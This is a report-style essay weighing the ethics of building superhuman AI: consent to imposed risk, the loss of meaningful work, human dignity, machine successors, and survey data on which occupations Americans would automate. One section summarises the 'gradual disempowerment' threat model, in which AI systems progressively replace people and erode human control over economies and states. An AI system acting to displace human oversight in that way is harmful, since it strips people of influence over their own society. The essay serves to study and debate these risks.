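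A limited agreement would be easier to check. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that the biggest data centers were idle. A company can also pause alone, but only until its competitors catch up, and Bostrom thinks any lead now amounts to a few months. Rivalry is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by one company or country alone, but a much weaker one against a pause that its rivals join and can verify.

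Developers can change their positions when cooperation seems possible. According to Häggström, Amodei insisted in his 2026 essay that pushing ahead was the only option. In September, Amodei called on the leading American companies to slow down together. Such a deal would not bind Chinese companies.

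## Arguments about consent, meaning and human standing

Perhaps nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives, even when the odds are good. Superhuman AI would affect more than eight billion people, and a few companies are deciding whether to build it. Some people would object even if it were perfectly safe, because it could make human effort pointless or leave machines running society. Others would welcome machines as humanity's successors.

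### Imposing a risk on everyone

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has asked almost none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

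The underlying principle comes from the philosophy of risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) proposes that people have a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to danger by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. It is hard to say what could override it.

Hansson thinks a larger benefit to other people is not always enough to justify putting someone at risk. He describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in a repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas over 10,000 neighbors, who will each have a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him.

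He then looks for a rule about when one person may put another at risk:

| The risk is acceptable if | Problem with the rule |
|---|---|
| Its total benefits outweigh it | A factory could endanger its neighbors to enrich people elsewhere |
| The person at risk gains more than she loses | Nobody could drive, because most drivers do nothing for the people they endanger |
| She gains more than she loses when everyone may impose the same risk | It doesn't allow people to trade different risks, such as pollution from two different factories |
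| The whole system of risk-taking works to her advantage | One class of workers could bear most of the danger for a tiny gain |
| The system works to her advantage and is fair | Hansson's own proposal, which he calls preliminary |

A supporter of superhuman AI could argue that it meets the last rule, because everyone would face the same danger and could share in the cures and the wealth. But nobody has settled who would get those benefits.

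People also differ in how much risk they would accept. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if the chance of extinction were below 2%. A healthy parent of small children might accept far less risk, and someone dying of cancer far more, so Aaronson's limit doesn't determine how much either of them should have to bear. The limit would also be much too high if applied to each new model, because at a 2% risk per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

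Small risks cause trouble for any right of this kind. Making toast creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbor, but the neighbor has no right to forbid it. In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith explains why counting only risks above some threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a man picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. The stranger's chance of dying is one in 600,000, yet the man has clearly violated her rights. A threshold would also let people get around the right by spreading a risk thinly. If a polluter exposes each of a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is more than 60%.

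Smith suggests that it matters how normal the harm would be, as well as how probable. If the toaster burned down the house, that would need an explanation, such as a faulty wire, but the gun going off would not, because someone had loaded it. By this standard, people who think present methods would ordinarily lead to catastrophe should see building superhuman AI as similar to firing the gun, while people who think catastrophe would require some unusual malfunction should see it as closer to making toast.

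The distinction matters less if AI researchers are roughly right about the odds. In 2023, their mean estimate of the risk was 16%, almost the same as the one-in-six chance from a single ordinary revolver. Their median estimate was 5%, which is 30,000 times the risk in Smith's example.

Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to build superintelligence because he believes it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That may be a good reason if his involvement makes the outcome safer. But it doesn't give him anyone's consent, since one person endangering a stranger doesn't give another person the right to do it too.

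### The reply that nobody voted on electricity

Supporters of building superhuman AI can reply that nobody held a vote on the steam engine, electricity or the internet, and that none of them would exist if everyone had a veto. Hansson and Häggström both accept the point about vetoes. If every risk required everyone's consent, any one person could stop others from driving or heating their homes with coal. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't fit projects that affect whole societies, but he still thinks AI companies need some form of democratic consent.

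The historical claim is also not quite true. In 1978 Austrians voted against starting up a finished nuclear power station, by a margin of less than one percentage point, and the station never ran. Nobody voted on whether to have cars, but legislatures have since passed laws on speed limits, licenses and exhaust fumes.

Superhuman AI also differs from earlier technologies in scale and reversibility. Bad traffic laws kill people, but survivors can count the deaths and change the laws. Hansson notes that chance variation averages out over thousands of road accidents, so a policy with fewer expected deaths will almost certainly save lives. This averaging doesn't apply to a single event that could kill everyone, and if it did kill everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

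The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is one precedent for knowingly taking such a risk. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought this very unlikely, though they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable." The test went ahead without the public's knowledge. The three physicists were right, but they could base their answer on well-understood physics, and nobody has a comparable calculation for superhuman AI.

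If universal consent is impossible, people who impose a risk might still owe everyone else a justification. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the burden of proof should fall on supporters of AGI to show that its risks are manageable. The paper does not conclude that governments should ban AGI. It raises the possibility that general intelligence is itself dangerous in the long run, in which case giving AI the right goals would not be enough. The evidence for this is weak, since humanity, the main example of general intelligence, still exists. The argument about the burden of proof doesn't depend on that possibility, because the possible harm is irreversible either way. But patients who will die without new treatments could also ask opponents of superhuman AI to justify the delay.

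### What majority opposition adds

In a September 2026 Bryson Gillette poll, 58% of American voters opposed companies building superhuman AI. This undermines one possible defense of the companies, that the public has silently agreed to the work by using AI products and electing governments that allow it.

Majority opposition doesn't establish that the companies are violating anyone's rights. If each person has a right not to be endangered by others, she has it even when 58% of her neighbors favor building the AI. An opponent who relies on majority rule would have to drop the objection if most people came to support building it. The poll also covers only Americans, who are about 4% of the people at risk, and it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

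A poll is also not a democratic decision. Häggström thinks real consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well. In August 2025 he wrote that neither condition held.

Anthropic has published the principles it wants its Claude models to follow. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that this makes the company transparent but does not give it democratic authority. The essay adds that Anthropic's own research had already shown that public input works.

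Whether the public should choose an AI's values is a harder question than whether people should have a say in a risk to everyone's life, because objecting to a risk of death doesn't require showing that anyone is coerced. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) explains that people who object to expert control as coercion must first show that an AI's rules can coerce its users.

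### Work that a machine can do better

Suppose a mathematician named Ines has spent nine years on a conjecture that a machine can now prove overnight. She might lose her income if her university no longer needs her. She might keep her salary but lose her status if people stop admiring anyone for work a machine can do much faster. Even if she kept both, she might no longer see the point of working on the problem.

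The economist John Maynard Keynes thought the loss of paid work could be good news. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that within a century people in advanced countries would be four to eight times richer and might work only 15 hours a week. But he expected them to find the leisure difficult, and feared a general "nervous breakdown" among people who had spent their lives striving.

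Incomes in Britain and the United States have grown about as much as Keynes predicted, but full-time employees there still work more than twice the 15 hours a week he expected. Part of the explanation is a distinction he drew in the same essay between needs that people have regardless of what their neighbors own and the desire to feel superior to those neighbors, which may have no limit. A government could replace Ines's income by sending everyone a check, but this wouldn't restore her status, because a payment that everyone receives wouldn't put her ahead of anyone.

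The philosopher John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), argues that many people would be better off without jobs, since work often leaves them insecure, under an employer's control and short of time for anything else. He worries more about machines taking over science and other activities through which people achieve things, because an achievement has to come from a person's own effort and skill. If a machine proves a conjecture, a mathematician who was working on it hasn't achieved anything, even though the world has gained a theorem.

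Danaher's preferred solution is a life built largely around games, broadly defined. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but chooses to hit it with a club, and Ines could likewise refuse the machine's help and look for her own proof. Chess gives this idea some support, since people still play it and admire human champions decades after computers surpassed the best human players.

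But hardly anyone ever needed the result of a chess game, whereas Ines wanted to find out whether her conjecture was true and tell other people. The machine has already done both. She could still try to understand why the conjecture is true, which a correct proof doesn't always make clear. The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is far too long for anyone to read. Her explanation would be useful to others until a machine could give them a better one.

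In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people don't need jobs, from deep redundancy, in which much of what they do in their free time becomes unnecessary too. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or to choose their own furniture if a machine could better predict what they would like.

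Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake and purposes they set for themselves or each other. Some goals also require a particular person to achieve them. If Ines promised her dying teacher that she would find a proof herself, a machine can't keep that promise for her.

The loss of meaningful work is a weak reason to hold back machines when other people badly need the results. Nobody would ask a cancer patient to wait for a cure so that an oncologist could feel useful. The loss is a better reason in pure mathematics, where few people suffer if a conjecture stays open for another ten years. Ines also has a complaint about consent, because her problem will stay solved even if she refuses to use the machine.

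### Losing control of society gradually

Ines's university might respond by training fewer mathematicians. This would save money, but eventually few people would be able to judge what the machines were doing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that many individually reasonable decisions to replace people could end human control over society, even if no AI ever rebelled. They argue that:

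1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and shopping, and also because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
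5. Problems in one system spread to others, for example when companies use their wealth to shape regulation.
6. People could therefore lose all meaningful power, and perhaps even the ability to feed themselves.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because employers need their work. If AI did the work instead, wages would no longer give people influence over what companies make. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would probably lose business to faster competitors.

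Governments also treat citizens better when they need them. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reasons to educate them and give them rights, while states funded by oil can more easily ignore them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position to the oil-funded states. It could also use automated police, which wouldn't refuse an order to attack protesters.

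Harmful ideologies have had a natural limit, since an ideology that killed off its followers would die with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after it had ruined the people who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people's incomes double while the economy grows a hundredfold, and AI systems control the rest of the spending. People's share of spending falls from 100% to 2%. If the AI systems then bid up the price of land tenfold, a person's doubled income buys a fifth as much land as before.

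Governments might try to prevent this by taxing AI and giving everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. This is a serious problem, though countries with strong institutions might keep them after AI takes over most work. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one despite its enormous oil revenue. But Norway still needs its people to work, so its experience is only a partial test.

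*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. For example, mass unemployment might lead voters to shut down data centers while they still could. This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, though AI progress had shown no sign of stopping by late 2026.

Some people might not mind losing control if AI governed better than politicians. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) surveys several theories of democracy that bear on this. Hélène Landemore argues that diverse groups deliberating together make better decisions than even very capable individual experts, though a superhuman AI might be an exception. Thomas Christiano instead argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognize. An AI could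 make excellent decisions without meeting this requirement.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require superhuman AI, since expert-level AI that costs less than human workers could be enough to replace them. Banning only superhuman AI wouldn't prevent it. Making every AI obey its owner wouldn't prevent it either, because owners would still have reasons to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest at least measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI makes.

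### Human dignity and machine successors

The Catholic Church holds that human worth doesn't depend on outperforming machines. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI from January 2025, treats intelligence as an essential part of how God made humans in his own image. It describes human intelligence as a faculty of the person "in his or her entirety," which is much more than skill at tasks (quoted in Wollowski, 2026, *Human vs Machine Intelligence*). The note presents AI as a tool that performs tasks but cannot think (Tornielli, 2025, *AI*). It also warns against regarding AI as a person, deifying it or using it to replace human interactions (9colonne, *The Vatican speaks out*).

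Pope Leo XIV has since written an encyclical, a major papal letter, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date connects AI with the Church's teaching on labor, because Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers in *Rerum Novarum*. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* reports that Leo XIV called for international dialogue on AI in July.

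The idea that human dignity doesn't depend on ability is a weak reason to forbid superhuman AI. If it is true, a machine can't take away people's dignity by outperforming them, just as a cleverer person doesn't make others less valuable. It is a better reason not to treat the machine as more important than people, and one can accept it without believing in God. The claim that AI cannot think is more open to dispute, especially now that AI has helped to prove new mathematical theorems. The Church can answer that solving problems is only part of thinking.

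Some technologists hope that machines will eventually take humanity's place. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would carry on its culture and surpass it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), has a similar view. In *The future of AI* (2026), he describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure." According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he has also said that creating superintelligent agents would take several decades and be an "unalloyed good."

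Sutton's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, because something can be inevitable and still be bad. He also argues, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong. But this could equally be a reason not to build them. If an AI would deserve freedom and freeing it would endanger everyone, the safest way to avoid wronging anybody is not to create it.

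In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) discusses three main positions on the ethics of human extinction. Some people think extinction would be bad only if it happened in a bad way, such as through suffering and early death. Others think it would also be bad because humanity would lose its future achievements. A few think a world without people would be better. Machine successors might reduce the loss of future achievements by continuing science and art, though perhaps not if they had no experiences of their own. Continuing this work would not make up for killing the people alive at the time.

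A more cautious version of the successor view is that people should hand over control only to machines that deserve it. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Faggella interviews Sutton for a series on how to define and create a "worthy successor." Even if people could agree on a definition, they would need to know that a machine met it before giving up control, and they might not be able to correct a mistake.

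The comparison with children also leaves out consent. Parents who have a child don't replace their neighbors' children, but anyone who built a successor to humanity would be deciding for every family. This fits badly with Sutton's own politics. He opposes centralized control of AI and favors decentralized cooperation, but a few companies choosing who comes after humanity would be an extremely centralized decision.

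## Which jobs people would let machines take over

Someone who doesn't want an AI therapist may expect it to give bad advice, or may think a therapist should be human however good the advice is. The first objection should fade as AI improves, but the second is a matter of principle, so a better machine won't change it. A poll that only measures whether people want AI in a job can't separate these objections, so it is a poor guide to what people will accept once AI does the job well.

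### 940 occupations, judged twice

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate performance from principle in *Performance or Principle* (October 2025). They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, using quotas to match the census. Each person judged ten occupations picked at random, which gave 23,570 ratings. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, describe the steps:

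1. The respondent reads the occupation's official title and a standard description.
2. She says whether AI, with its current capabilities, should assist workers with the core tasks (augmentation) and whether it should do those tasks entirely (automation).
3. She imagines that AI can outperform humans at the core tasks "at a much lower cost," and answers both questions again.

Majorities supported automating 30% of the occupations (about 280) with present AI and 58% (about 550) with better and cheaper AI. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that support for augmentation was 94–96%, so better AI could hardly raise it. Friis and Riley conclude that resistance to AI in most occupations is about performance.

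The automation percentages are shares of occupations, not of people or jobs. An occupation with 51% support counts the same as one with 90%, so if support for many occupations rose from 45% to 55%, the overall percentage would jump even though few people had changed their minds. Administrative law judges count as much as cashiers, although there are far more cashiers. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so its result has a margin of error of about 20 points. Many of these errors cancel out across 940 occupations, which makes the overall rise much more reliable than the result for any one occupation.

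### How Friis and Riley measured moral repugnance

*Moral repugnance* is the judgment that using AI for something is wrong in itself, however well the AI performs. Economists and sociologists already used repugnance to explain why societies forbid some profitable trades, such as the sale of organs.

Friis and Riley measured moral repugnance toward using AI in each occupation with seven statements, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." They averaged each person's answers into a score from 1 to 7, then averaged the scores of everyone who rated the occupation. They classed handing an occupation to AI as morally repugnant if the whole 95% confidence interval for its average was above the midpoint of 4, and as morally permissible if the whole interval was below 4. If the interval included 4, they classed people as ambivalent.

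About 12% of occupations, or some 110, were off limits by this test. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists scores from both ends of the scale:

| High repugnance | Score | Low repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
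| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

People name similar work when they answer in their own words. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked voters in April 2026 what people should do for a living and a sense of purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Nearly 1,000 answered, and care and human connection were among the main themes, along with skilled trades.

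The 12% figure depends partly on how many people rated each occupation. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 (an assumed figure), 25 ratings give an interval of about 0.6 on either side of the average. An occupation would then need an average of about 4.6 to count as off limits. With 100 ratings, an average of about 4.3 would be enough, so more occupations would qualify.

The off-limits occupations are presumably among the 42% that lacked majority support even with better AI. If so, about 30% of occupations are neither off limits nor acceptable to a majority, and opinion about them could shift toward accepting or rejecting automation.

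The occupations that people resist automating tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately White and female workers. Friis and Riley warn that by protecting these jobs, public resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality while somewhat reducing inequality between men and women.

### A file clerk and a childcare worker

A respondent asked about file clerks may at first oppose automation because she thinks present AI would lose records. That reason disappears when she imagines AI that files better and more cheaply, and the job's low repugnance score suggests that few people have another reason to object. Clerks are among the workers for whom resistance faded most, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

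When a respondent is asked about childcare workers, imagining better AI makes little difference to her answer. The institute reports "complete rejection" of AI in such jobs, even when it is better, faster and cheaper. That is probably an overstatement, since some people could have no objection even with an average score of 5.86 out of 7.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a machine to outperform a childcare worker. A robot might prevent more accidents, but if part of the job is to give a child the affection of another person, a machine can't do that part. Respondents who object on principle may therefore also doubt that a machine could do the whole job better.

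People may also accept AI for some tasks within a job but not others, a distinction that a single rating for the whole job would hide. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to AI. One lecturer used it to find the key points for a lecture but wouldn't let it write the whole lecture, because the result wouldn't be her own contribution.

### What makes a use of AI acceptable

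Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 American adults about 100 uses of AI. Each person saw 12 of them, ticked which of five qualities applied, and rated how acceptable each use was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The qualities were being risky, creating benefit, being dishonest, being unnatural and reducing accountability. The table leaves out dishonesty, which few people saw in these five uses:

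| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tedious work such as data entry | 5.40 | 23% | 87% | 9% | 40% |
| Customer service without humans | 5.12 | 22% | 67% | 25% | 55% |
| Replacing a worker because AI is more efficient | 3.68 | 35% | 63% | 40% | 44% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 26% | 50% | 67% |
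| A robot caring for children | 1.89 | 86% | 15% | 78% | 47% |

The five qualities predicted 91% of the variation in acceptability between uses, while risk and benefit alone predicted 70%. This suggests that people care about more than risks and benefits, but they may also attribute bad qualities to any use they already dislike. To correct for this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, and the share the five qualities predicted fell to 47%. An earlier German study by Brauner and colleagues found that perceived risk and benefit explained most of the differences between 71 AI scenarios, with benefit mattering more.

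The childcare robot got a low rating both for what it might do and for what it is, since most people called it risky and most called it unnatural. Eriksson and colleagues' formula for personal uses can separate the two:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risky + 2.72 × beneficial − 1.16 × dishonest − 1.59 × unnatural − 0.11 × reduces accountability

For the robot, the formula gives 1.99, close to the actual 1.89. If nobody thought the robot risky, 87% saw a benefit (the same share as for data entry), and as many people as before called it unnatural, the formula would give 4.85, which is mildly acceptable. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the job would stay off limits however good AI becomes.

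This calculation extrapolates well beyond the data, because none of the personal uses was rated both as unnatural as the robot and as beneficial as data entry. The nearest case, relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis, scored 4.25, slightly above neutral; 58% called it unnatural and 62% called it beneficial. People who find a robot nanny repellent might also refuse to call it beneficial, whatever it did. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that every use people now consider off limits will stay that way.

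In *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon report four experiments on letting machines judge people's moral character. People's acceptance of this was related to the quality they expected of the scores, even though it seems like a use they would reject on principle.

There is also evidence that the convictions are real. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants did not oppose AI in the four uses studied, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), people who scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less. But people are not very good at predicting what would change their minds, and someone who dislikes AI for practical reasons would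 also use it less.

A better test would raise the machine's performance step by step and see who comes to accept it. In May 2026, Chan and Kurtis registered such an experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with about 1,500 Americans and two uses of AI, judging court cases and controlling weapons. Respondents choose between human decisions and an AI system whose stated advantage grows from 1% to as much as 100%. Those who refuse at every level object for reasons other than performance, at least in their stated choices. The experiment also tests whether people will pay to act on their views, by letting them give up part of a bonus to change a donation to a group that opposes such AI.

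### How far to trust the 58%

There are several problems with reading Friis and Riley's result as a sign that Americans are ready to hand most work to machines as soon as the machines are good enough.

Survey respondents were told that the AI is better, but in real life they would have to be convinced. Opinions of AI's performance are improving slowly. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by 7 points for driving and 5 points for medical advice, according to Gallup. Yet the share who thought AI did more harm than good was about the same in both years. The same respondents also answered both of the survey's scenarios in turn, and some may have changed their answers because they thought they were expected to.

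Respondents could also support both automation and augmentation, instead of choosing between them. A Quinnipiac University Poll in March 2026 did offer a choice, asking Americans whose reading of a medical scan they would rely on if AI were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose AI alone, while 81% wanted AI and a human together and 14% wanted only the human. People might well be content to let AI work alone on tasks that aren't a matter of life and death, such as filing. But if most people prefer augmentation whenever they can have it, the 58% shows the automation they would tolerate rather than what they want.

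Respondents mostly rated occupations other than their own. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* reports that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but would prefer a robot if the job were their own. Being replaced by a robot hurts their self-image less, though they see it as a greater threat to their economic future. Workers' ratings of their own tasks are better evidence of what they would accept for themselves.

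Finally, the questions mention a much lower cost but not the worker who loses her income. Eriksson and colleagues did mention her when they asked about replacing a worker because AI is more efficient, and respondents on average rated this slightly unacceptable. In 2017, Pew Research Center asked whether businesses were justified in automating jobs if they could get better work at lower cost, or whether there should be limits on how many jobs they could replace. Limits were favored by 58%, while 41% said businesses were justified. The poll is old, but it describes the machines in much the same way as Friis and Riley do. A person could consistently want such limits and still accept automation in more than half of all occupations, as long as it didn't happen everywhere at once.

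The 58% is therefore best read as the share of occupations where most people have no decisive objection to a machine doing the work. It doesn't show that they would vote to replace the workers.

### Accepting the parts and rejecting the whole

Superhuman AI would do the cognitive part of nearly every occupation on Friis and Riley's list better than people. The public seems willing to let better AI take over most of these occupations one at a time, but 64% of respondents to the 2025 Future of Life Institute survey said nobody should build superhuman AI, at least until it was safe.

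These views are less contradictory than they look. Suppose each person would accept automation in a different, randomly chosen 60% of occupations. Every occupation would then have about 60% support, but nobody would support automating all of them. The two surveys also cover different acts, since people can want a machine kept out of a job without objecting to someone building one that can do it.

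Even so, something has to explain why people would accept better machines in most jobs but refuse to let anyone build a machine that is better at all of them. There are at least five possible explanations.

Friis and Riley's respondents imagined AI that was better and cheaper, and the question mentioned no dangers. The Future of Life Institute's respondents had just rated human extinction and loss of control as reasons not to build superhuman AI. Some of the difference between the two surveys' results must come from what respondents had read.

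**Control.** Americans dislike AI they can't check or overrule. Following AI advice too complex for any human to understand scored only 3.06 in Eriksson and colleagues' study, and 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents would be unwilling to take a job with an AI supervisor. An office manager can check an AI filing system and switch it off, but people may not be able to do that with AI that outperforms them at everything.

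A file clerk who loses her job to AI can look for work as a receptionist, but not if AI does every office job better and more cheaply. If every occupation were automated, most people could no longer sell their labor. Giving everyone a check might not be enough, since Americans prefer a job guarantee to a basic income, according to Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*.

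A company that owns AI better than people at everything might control much of the economy, unlike a company that sells filing software. In a CBS News poll (2026), 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. People who hold this view might accept the same AI from a different owner.

Superhuman AI would be able to do the work of judges and therapists, which many people want to reserve for humans on principle. Some may also object to machines surpassing humanity, even if the machines never took anyone's job.

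An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one part of the description at a time:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents had read | Give the same benefits and dangers for AI in one job and AI in all of them | The gap between the two answers mostly disappears |
| Control | State that humans can reliably check and stop the AI | Opposition to superhuman AI falls sharply |
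| Livelihoods | Vary the share of occupations affected, with and without guaranteed work or income | Opposition grows with the share, but much less with the guarantee |
| Power | Vary the owner between a company, a government and all citizens equally | Opposition depends on the owner |
| Principle | Reserve the off-limits jobs for humans by law | Opposition falls if the worry is about those jobs, and stays if it is about being surpassed |

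The 2025 survey partly tests the control explanation. About half of the opponents would accept superhuman AI once scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, so control could account for much of their opposition. Those who said "never" either wouldn't trust any such assurance or have some other reason for opposing it.

For that group, livelihoods and principle seem more promising explanations than power, because someone who objects only to the owner has no reason to say that nobody should ever build it. Chan and Kurtis's method could help distinguish the first two. Researchers could raise the number of occupations in which AI outdoes people, with and without a guaranteed income for everyone, and record where each person starts to object. Someone worried about her livelihood should tolerate far more automation with the guarantee, while someone who objects to being surpassed should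 stop at about the same point either way.

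## What skilled workers say about the automation of their own work

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but most American workers aren't worried about losing their own job to it. Both fears grew between the Quinnipiac University Poll of April 2025 and the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026:

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
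| Employed adults worried that AI might make their own job obsolete | 21% | 30% |

In 2026, all 1,397 adults answered the first question, including retired people and students, while only the 800 with jobs answered the second. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer jobs.

Workers who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but expect to keep their own could be right about both. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would still keep theirs. "Obsolete" is also a strong word. An accountant might expect lower pay or a smaller team without expecting her job to disappear.

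The rise from 21% to 30% is too large to be chance. If the 2025 poll had the same design effect as the 2026 one, the margin of error for the change is about 5 points. Quinnipiac found about as much worry in May 2023 as in April 2025, so nearly all of the increase came within a year.

White-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to worry about their own jobs (32% to 22%), and women more likely than men (39% to 23%). About half of white-collar workers used AI at work, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers, so they had more chance to see what it could do. Among the youngest adults, 81% expected fewer jobs, but only 26% of those with a job worried about losing it. Some young people working outside offices may be more afraid of never getting an office job than of losing their current job to a machine.

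The age pattern is uncertain, though. In a CBS News poll of 2,064 adults in May 2026, 65% expected fewer jobs, close to Quinnipiac's figure. But people under 30 were the least likely to expect this, at 57%. In the same poll, 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers and 68% thought they were trying to make people's tasks easier, so at least 46% thought both.

### Which of their own tasks workers would hand over

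Asking workers about individual tasks, rather than a whole job, can show which parts of their work they would be glad to lose. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks done on a computer, such as analyzing a borrower's credit data. Workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. After a recorded interview about their work, they considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether automating it might threaten their job. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do the task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

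The average rating was above 3 for 46% of tasks. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. Shao and colleagues count anything above 3 as a positive attitude, but 3 on this scale means "moderately," not "neutral." So on average, workers had a more than moderate desire to hand over nearly half of the tasks, and they probably had some desire to hand over many of the others.

These workers came from LinkedIn and two online platforms for paid work, Prolific and Upwork, so they may be more comfortable with AI than most workers. Each task had only about eight ratings on average, so the overall pattern is much more reliable than the result for any one task.

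When workers rated automating a task 3 or higher, the most common reason, given in 69% of cases, was that it would free up time for high-value work. They also said that the task was repetitive (47%), that AI might improve the quality (47%) and that the task was stressful (26%). The 69% is a share of favorable ratings, not of workers. Automation would free up a worker's time for such work only if she keeps her job and gets the time saved.

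Workers expressed distrust of AI more often than fear of being replaced by it. When the interviewer asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% said something negative. Of these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23% feared replacement and 16% disliked its lack of human qualities. So only about 6% of all the workers brought up replacement unprompted. When Quinnipiac asked workers about replacement directly that same spring, 21% said they worried about it.

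Artists, designers and media workers were the most reluctant, with average ratings above 3 for only 17% of their tasks. Several welcomed help with organizing their work but not creating it, and one said they would "never use AI to like replace artists." Across all occupations, workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed or thought protected their jobs, although both correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22).

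### What workers want and what AI can do

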